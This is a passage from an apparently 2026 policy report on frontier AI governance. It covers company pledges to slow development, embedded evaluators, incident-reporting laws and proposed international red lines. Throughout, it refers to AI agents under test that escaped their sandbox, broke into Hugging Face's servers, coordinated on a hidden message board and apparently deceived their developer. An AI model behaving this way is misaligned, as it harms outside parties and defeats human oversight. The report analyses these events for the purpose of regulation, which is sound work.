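He ranked the possible global agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Such a ban is close to what Türk means by a red line. An agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder to reach, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

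An outside evaluator embedded at OpenAI in late May might have heard about the agents' message board and reported it, which could have made a difference in the summer. Amodei pointed to banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Those supervisors work for a public authority and a bank cannot send them away, but an AI company can revoke the access of an evaluator it has invited.

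Amodei partly anticipated this problem in his essay by calling on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment. He wanted legal requirements as well as self-regulation, so his position was closer to Türk's than the phrase "nowhere near sufficient" suggests. Türk welcomed the proposal, as Global Issues reported, but also wanted governments to act urgently.

### What the other companies endorsed

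Berkowitz (2026) recorded the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote at 12:30 p.m., "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." That evening, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work.

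Only Altman added a specific promise. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them too, ABC News reported. He had also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Musk's three-word statement did not commit xAI to any specific action, and Hassabis approved only of the general direction.

Some of the agreement predated the essay. In July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but differed over Washington's role, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*. The agreement on the pace of development was new in September.

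Berkowitz suggested that, with midterm elections 51 days away and members of Congress demanding action on AI, publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it had not chosen. If that was the motive, the pledges are weaker evidence that companies act on safety without being legally required to, because the prospect of a law helped produce them.

Several critics suspected Anthropic of trying to shape the rules in its own favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", a barrier that protects an established company from competitors.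 The suspicion is more plausible for the limits on speed than for the evaluators, because the leader stays in front if every company slows down equally, while evaluators burden the leader too.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, people would know their offer was an election-season stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets control of its own regulator.

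### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, soon after OpenAI promised to let outsiders in, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

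OpenAI responded on 9 October that its investigation had found that the three researchers it had fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, noted that the company gave no further specifics.

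The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI, and the letter's three signatories said he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

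Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company has good reason to protect security details that could help a thief, and a researcher may honestly consider a document harmless when the security team does not. Balesni removed some details, though perhaps not enough. But OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and chose the penalty, and it gave the public nothing to check.

Whoever is right, the case matters for embedded evaluators, who learn a good deal from employees willing to talk. The three researchers wrote that the company's communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors. If an engineer thinks that speaking frankly with METR could get them fired, an evaluator may still miss another message board, even with access to the company's offices and systems.

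### Anthropic's second essay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei announced that the company was slowing down on its own in some respects. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described these as first steps that he hoped to formalise over time:

- Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
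- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment.

He said no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve its models' alignment and to protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Even six weeks of their work would total more than eleven person-years. The first embedded evaluators had also started by then.

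Amodei described six weeks as "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) compared this with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss, though many things affect a single day's trading.

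### How much time the pledges buy

The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the pledges' effects. In its model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considered this a slight underestimate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate how the waiting period would affect the arrival of superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

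| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Longer wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | With 60–90 days, about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | With 60 days, 126 days later |

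The effects are small because research continues during the delays. Anthropic's staff can run smaller experiments while the big training run is on hold, and during the 14 days they can use the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had written in September of gaining a year or two, but neither the pledges nor the longer wait he proposes would gain close to that much time.

These figures are rough, and Lifland stressed the wide uncertainty. Both groups relied on the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The estimates for the waiting period also assume that developers keep to it throughout a rapid acceleration, when they would be most tempted to drop it. But days of delay don't capture all of the pledges' value. Moving 100 people to safety work may help even if the dangerous model arrives on nearly the same date, and Lifland saw some benefit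 in practising a waiting period before anyone badly needs one.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, was less patient. He had earlier compared the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the driver's reduced speed from 50 km/h to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

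Lifland's group also wants AI research and development to stop. It would pause the work as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". They differ mainly over how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks the risks can become very small with the right choices, and that an extra year or two would help greatly. Lifland's group thinks alignment will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If the group is right, no slowdown by American companies alone would be long enough.

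### The view that slowing down is a mistake

Other critics think Amodei is already giving up too much. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used in the race, spoke against a slowdown two days before the first essay. Parekh (2026) sided with him in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Huang could be right even though he has a commercial interest in the race.

Sacks and others in Silicon Valley argued that if American companies slow down, adversaries without the same worries will catch up. Amodei accepts much of this, and wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. He thinks there is room for a useful slowdown within that limit, while his critics would rather keep the whole lead. Neither side knows how long the lead will last. A six-week delay would use up little of a 6-to-12-month lead, but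 a two-year delay would exceed it.

Delay also harms people by making them wait longer for cures. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Delaying those cures is worthwhile only if it makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely, and estimates of that depend on judgements like Hubinger's.

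### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Competition law is an obstacle to the second step of Amodei's plan. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit how fast they improve their products could easily count as one. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding among its members, rejecting its argument that the ban protected the public from unsafe work.

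A company that decides on its own to slow down or admit evaluators does not have this problem. Altman was therefore probably right to say that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, but this does not mean OpenAI could agree with Anthropic and Google to limit how fast they develop AI.

Alaga and Schuett addressed this problem in their 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing*. In their scheme, testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work, and the other developers do the same once notified. They all resume when they have adequate precautions. The researchers considered several versions, from purely voluntary to legally required, and singled out antitrust law as an obstacle. The compulsory version largely avoids it, because companies that obey a statute are not making a deal with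 one another. Governments could also pass an antitrust exemption. Either way, companies would need the state's help for the part of the plan that could slow the whole industry. This supports Türk's position better than his quoted remarks about self-regulation do.

### Pledges and laws

Voluntary steps do have advantages over legislation. On the day of the first essay, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and it was working with them less than twelve weeks later. Few legislatures could act that quickly. Lawmakers can also learn from the 14-day experiment before they require a longer wait by law.

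Amodei thinks good practice spreads between companies, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the effect but objected that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence by trying to stay ahead of them.

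However, Anthropic can drop any of its pledges, and it judges for itself whether it has kept them. It will decide in January whether safety has improved enough to start training, and it decides which models advance "the frontier of capabilities" and so trigger the 14-day wait. Even an honest company can get such questions wrong, and commercial pressure always favours going ahead. METR's October review had already found Anthropic's own account of its risks far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. Embedded evaluators can help if they are allowed to publish what they find.

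A company also has more to lose by keeping a pledge when the pledge matters most. If Anthropic waits while a rival trains a stronger model, it may lose customers, staff and the influence that its race to the top depends on.

Amodei's own answer, proposed in the second essay, is a US law that would require frontier companies to assess the risks of each new model, disclose serious incidents and admit embedded evaluators. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would apply to everyone. The government could also block a model's release or its training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The proposal covers much of what Türk had asked host states to do, and the power to block training goes further than any demand the press quoted from his letter.

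Two other parts of the proposal count against the suspicion that Anthropic is writing rules to suit itself. Amodei wants US states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and he wants companies that fail to take reasonable care to stay liable for harm they cause, even if they complied with the new law. A company looking for protection would more likely ask Congress to override the states and limit lawsuits.

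Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models. He expects officials to face contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities.

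## Laws that already require what the letter asks

Part of what Türk demanded on 14 September was already law. The European Union and California required frontier developers to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois had passed similar laws that were not yet in effect. But the American laws have a large gap. In August, a California official told state lawmakers that the July attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site.

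### Three American states

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so some states have passed their own. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect the same day, though many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

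California and New York define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All three states place the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically, as Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). There are four kinds:

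1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person is injured or dies.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. The laws set the bar at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or dies.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to draw out such deception do not count.

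Türk's office would presumably want to hear about near misses. Only the fourth can apply before anyone suffers harm, so a near miss counts only if the model was deceptive and the deception revealed a greater danger of catastrophe.

California gives large developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, and less time if people are in imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois has the same two deadlines as New York, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026).

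The reports can be very short. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a report consists of the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. An official who wanted to know how an agent got out of its test environment would have to ask. New York's office will also accept reports from the public, so a company attacked by an AI agent could notify the state directly.

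California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $3 million in less than three hours, so the penalty alone is unlikely to change its behaviour. A lawsuit from the state would also bring bad publicity, which may worry the company more.

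### The European Union, South Korea and China

The EU's AI Act applies more widely. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, a hundred times New York's.

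A code of practice from July 2025 details how companies can meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, but it must still meet the Act's duties and can propose its own way of doing so. The code's deadline for a first report of an incident is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

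South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Türk probably had it in mind when he praised the country's "landmark steps" on 7 September, since it is Korea's main law on AI. Its safety duties apply to the most advanced systems, with a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

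The Korean law has no fixed deadline for reporting a particular incident. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A developer that neglects its safety duties would be fined only after ignoring an order to correct the problem, and the government promised at least a year without fines while companies adjusted. Türk therefore praised a law that requires less on incident reporting and penalties than he asked for in his letter.

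China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, have no computing or revenue threshold. They cover services offered to the public in China, but not models that a company develops and uses only internally. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

Separate Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter reporting deadlines than the European and American AI laws. Most network operators have four hours to report an incident that reaches the official grade of "relatively major", such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, in the most serious cases. But these rules mainly apply to the company whose network is affected,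 and were not written for AI developers whose agents attack someone else.

### One break-in under each law

Suppose an agent under test breaks into another company's servers. Nobody is hurt, and the developer finds out three days later. The developer is large enough for every law to cover it. Days in the table run from the break-in.

| Law | Must the developer report it? | Latest day, if it must |
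|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Probably, if the model is on sale in the EU; unclear if it is unreleased | Day 8 |
| California, SB 53 | Probably not | Day 18 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Probably not | Day 6 |
| Illinois (from 2027 at the earliest) | Probably not | Day 6 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No specific duty to report a single incident | None |
| China | Not under the generative AI rules; the hacked company may have to report a serious breach | Four hours after the hacked company's duty begins |

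Europe is the most likely to require a report because the code explicitly covers cyberattacks. However, the agent was being tested, and the AI Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A signatory could cite that exclusion to justify not reporting an incident with an unreleased model, but this would be risky because the code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

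In the American states, the answer depends on deception, and the bare example involves none. The July attack is a harder case. Arnold and Llerena, writing that month, thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but found it much less clear that the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 has an exclusion for tests, but it covers only those designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads too much into the exclusion when it states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

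California's emergency office gave its view at a hearing on 10 August, more than two weeks before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. Those reports contained better evidence of deception, including agents that aimed to make dishonestly obtained answers look legitimate. Those facts might change the legal answer, though someone would still have to show the increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that this is backwards, because officials need a report to find out whether an incident was deceptive or dangerous.

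The public would probably learn nothing from the developer's report, even where the law required one. California and New York exempt these reports from their public records laws. New York's office will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2028, so a reader might learn how many incidents there were but not whose models were involved. The EU also keeps such information confidential. The German wiki incident became public through Reuters, not through OpenAI's report to the Commission.

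The hacked company may be a better source. KQED pointed out that California already requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, while no comparable rule requires AI developers to publicly disclose what their models have done. In July, the first public account came from the hacked company, Hugging Face.

### Closing the reporting gap

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the break-in in the example if the agent could reach confidential data, and it does not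 require proof of deception.

Arnold and Llerena want broader reporting that covers anything unexpected that reveals advanced hacking or biological capabilities or a security failure. They would also let agencies investigate and adjust the rules as officials learn which incidents matter. To limit the burden, they suggest letting companies file a brief notice during an emergency and a full account afterwards, and leave less urgent matters for a periodic report.

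California and New York already require a version of the periodic report. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months unless the company sets or agrees to another schedule. The summaries could include an incident that falls short of the reporting threshold. Their weakness is that they cover only assessments a developer has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to do fewer assessments if its duty to report begins only when it assesses a risk and the law sets no minimum for assessments.

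### Who checks the company's claims

Türk also wanted host states to verify what AI models can do. Illinois will be the first American state to require annual outside audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

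*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that these audits will test whether a company follows its own published framework. A company that promised little could therefore pass easily. An auditor might also confirm that a developer ran every hacking test it promised without checking whether the results were right, so the audit would not necessarily verify what a model can do.

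New York requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to disclose how much those evaluators were involved with each new model, but sets no minimum. In California, Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law yet requires frontier developers to undergo an audit.

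California could have had compulsory audits much earlier, but in 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits and a way to shut models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the July incident. Nobody can test that claim, and Wiener was running for Congress when he made it, but the audits might at least have given outsiders an earlier look at OpenAI's controls.

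On 18 September 2026, four days after Türk's letter, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented the resulting recommendations two months later. They include independent testing during training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown. They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations would give Türk most of what he wanted on reporting and verification, but in November they were still only proposals.

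The EU currently comes closest to his demand. The code asks signatories to have independent evaluators assess their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. In South Korea the developer assesses its own system, though the ministry can investigate. Chinese authorities examine public AI services before launch, but mostly for forbidden content, such as political material, so a chatbot that is very good at breaking into servers could still pass.

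### Subpoenas and older powers

American authorities can sometimes use existing laws to demand answers from AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the FTC was looking into possible consumer protection violations and had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

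An FTC subpoena can demand much more than New York's "short and plain statement", including internal emails. But the FTC has to know enough to start an inquiry, and the legal test is whether a company treated consumers unfairly or misled them. A developer that honestly warned its customers about a dangerous model might face little risk under that law.

States can investigate too. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the July attack, Mission Local reported. In November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

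### The case against the state laws

One objection is that lawmakers are acting on too little evidence. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047, calling its concerns "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said after the July attack that they did not regret opposing the bill. The objection is much weaker now that AI agents have broken into real companies, but it still applies to rules that lock in a particular safety method.

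SB 53 partly addresses this problem. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends it as a way to gather evidence before regulating more heavily. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and the state checks their claims. So far California has relied on those claims much more than it has checked them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

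OpenAI and other large companies argued that the 2024 bill would hold back the AI economy. It is fair to object to the cost of audits, which take up security staff's time, but that objection hardly applies to a short form filed after a rare incident. New York will also charge large developers for the running costs of its new office.

In his 2024 veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". SB 53, which he later signed, is open to much the same criticism. Its revenue threshold spares small firms, but engineers keep finding ways to get more out of less computing power.

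Companies also object to following different rules in different states. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine sees the three laws as similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. The second view seems right for incident reporting, because the laws share a definition and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day one. The patchwork is more of a burden for audits and paperwork, and it could get worse if other states choose different definitions.

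One remedy would be pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Khanna prefers federal regulation, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from acting alone. A single national rule would be simpler, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and security experts that states lack. The New York law already lets its office accept a developer's compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, as long as the state gets a copy of each report.

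The danger is that Congress might remove the state laws and put little in their place. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, asking for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits as a minimum that states could exceed. According to The Next Web, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian that companies cannot complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". He also noted that some companies now asking for regulation had recently tried to overturn most state AI laws.

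### The lawmakers who asked for more than law

On 3 September, before Türk had said anything about existential risk, five legislators behind the New York, Illinois and California laws called on all frontier developers to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). Their own laws do not require such a framework. Outsiders would verify that the companies kept to it, and progress on safety would have to overtake progress on capabilities.

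The sponsors considered coordinated voluntary efforts of this kind "likely the only mechanisms capable" of preventing a catastrophe. They explained that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want the framework to replace legislation. Türk, by contrast, worried that companies would not restrain themselves without a law. The sponsors offered no way to enforce a voluntary agreement and did not address the antitrust problem it would raise.

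### Which demands are already law

The EU and California already require incident reporting, and New York will from January 2027 and Illinois by 2028. Of these, only the EU's rules are likely to cover a harmless break-in during testing. South Korea requires developers to monitor accidents, and China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but neither clearly requires an AI developer to report that its agent has escaped.

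Existing laws provide only part of the verification the letter asks for. The European Commission can test models in Europe, and auditors in Illinois will check company promises from 2028. None of these laws requires an independent tester to confirm what every frontier model can do before release.

Some large companies must by law carry out human rights due diligence, for example in France since 2017, but none of the AI laws compared here requires it of frontier developers as such. None of them requires the United States and China to align their rules, either.

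## International red lines for AI

Türk asked for "agreed red lines" but did not list any. Campaigners, scientists and human rights experts had already proposed several sets. Most proposals describe what AI should never do, but few explain how to measure compliance, who would check it, or what would happen to violators.

### The lists on offer

The best-known proposal is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people had signed it at the launch, and more than 300 by mid-2026. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the former High Commissioner Mary Robinson.

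Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out that the call does not specify any red lines. The campaign's website gives ten examples but endorses none of them, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This postponed the hardest negotiations, but it probably made signatures easier to collect, because people who disagree about facial recognition can still agree that some limits should exist.

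The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a more specific list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
2. unduly increase its own power and influence;
3. substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
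4. carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

The ban on deception protects the other four, since a test is of little use if the model can hide what it would do.

In 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights told states to set red lines on AI systems that are "fundamentally incompatible with human rights". Its examples, according to the United Nations' *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*, were remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them.

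The Elders' declaration of March 2026 names peace and security, human rights and the environment as areas for urgent action but proposes no red lines. At least seven of its signatories, including Robinson and Bengio, also signed the Global Call.

| Proposed ban | Global Call's examples | IDAIS | UN Working Group's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication without human approval | Yes | Yes | No |
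| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Serious cyberattacks by AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power-seeking; deceiving regulators | No | Yes | No |
| Systems that people cannot shut down | Yes | No | No |
| Weapons that kill without human control | Yes | No | No |
| Mass surveillance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Real-time facial recognition; predictive policing | No | No | Yes |

Mass surveillance is the only item on both a safety list and the Working Group's list. Autonomous weapons are another point of agreement, because Türk and Guterres both want to ban them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries, combines the two approaches. It discusses loss of control and biological weapons alongside political surveillance and criminal sentences decided by AI.

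The safety lists mostly restrain the companies that build AI, while the rights lists mostly restrain police forces, courts and ministries, which belong to the same governments that would have to agree to them. A government can ban self-replicating AI without giving up anything it does today, but a ban on mass surveillance would make some governments give up a practice they rely on. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance, but it has no inspectors or penalties. In *HRC63*, Türk (2026) named Angola, Myanmar and Serbia among the countries where digital surveillance was becoming a more powerful tool of repression.

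The two camps also disagree about how much scientific evidence a red line needs. Türk's office helped to organise a discussion of red lines at the Geneva meeting of 8 July. The Global Network Initiative reports that participants wanted to base the lines on human rights law and told policymakers not to wait for scientific consensus. This advice is sensible for predictive policing, because victims can document what happened to them, but less helpful for self-replication, because a regulator needs reliable tests to know whether a model has crossed the line.

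### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

A red line can forbid a use, a behaviour or a capability. A use is something people do with AI, such as scanning every face in a public square. A behaviour is something an AI system does, whether or not anyone asked for it, such as breaking into a server. A capability is something a system could do, even if it never has, such as designing a new pathogen.

Police can obey a ban on a particular use of AI by not using the system, and a court can punish them if they use it anyway. Governments would therefore enforce such bans mainly with penalties after a violation, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). For bans on AI behaviours, the paper also suggests design requirements that developers must meet beforehand. A ban on a capability has to work almost entirely in advance, because someone can steal or misuse a dangerous model as soon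 as it exists. But many dangerous capabilities, including hacking, also have good uses.

Small differences in wording can change whether a red line bans a behaviour or a capability. The Global Call's website lists self-replication under behaviours, but the text would prohibit systems "capable of" replicating without permission. A model that could copy itself but never had would violate a ban on the capability but not one on the behaviour.

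### What a workable line needs

A red line that governments can enforce needs a definition, a measurable threshold, a verifier and a consequence. The Chemical Weapons Convention has all four. It defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose, requires factories to declare certain chemicals above set quantities, and provides for inspections. A country that breaks the rules can lose its rights under the treaty and be referred to the UN Security Council. Inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes, according to the Global Call.

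Existing AI commitments are much less complete. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is fairly clear, but the two countries set up no way to check compliance. OpenAI's safety policy says the company will halt further development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The policy includes a definition and a threshold, but OpenAI checks its own compliance, and no outsider can punish it for continuing development.

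The first obstacle to setting a red line is often defining it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, suggests starting with one clearly acceptable case and one clearly unacceptable one, then having experts work through the cases in between until the grey area is negligible. This method would work well for Türk's remark about AI that "escapes its testing environment", because the summer's incidents provide many cases.

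### Turning the escape into a rule

The attack on Hugging Face was clearly unacceptable, but two of the published proposals would probably not cover it. The IDAIS red line applies only to attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and the July attack did little damage. The Global Call's examples of cyberattacks are attacks on critical infrastructure, mass theft of passwords and attacks that outpace repairs. The World Economic Forum's simpler red line, "No breaking into computer systems", would cover the Hugging Face attack.

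A rule based on Türk's remark might look like this:

| Part | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Definition | Before a test, the developer records which computers the AI system may use. The system escapes if it acts on any other computer without the owner's permission. |
| Threshold | One successful command on an outsider's computer crosses the line. The developer must report failed attempts, but they do not cross it. |
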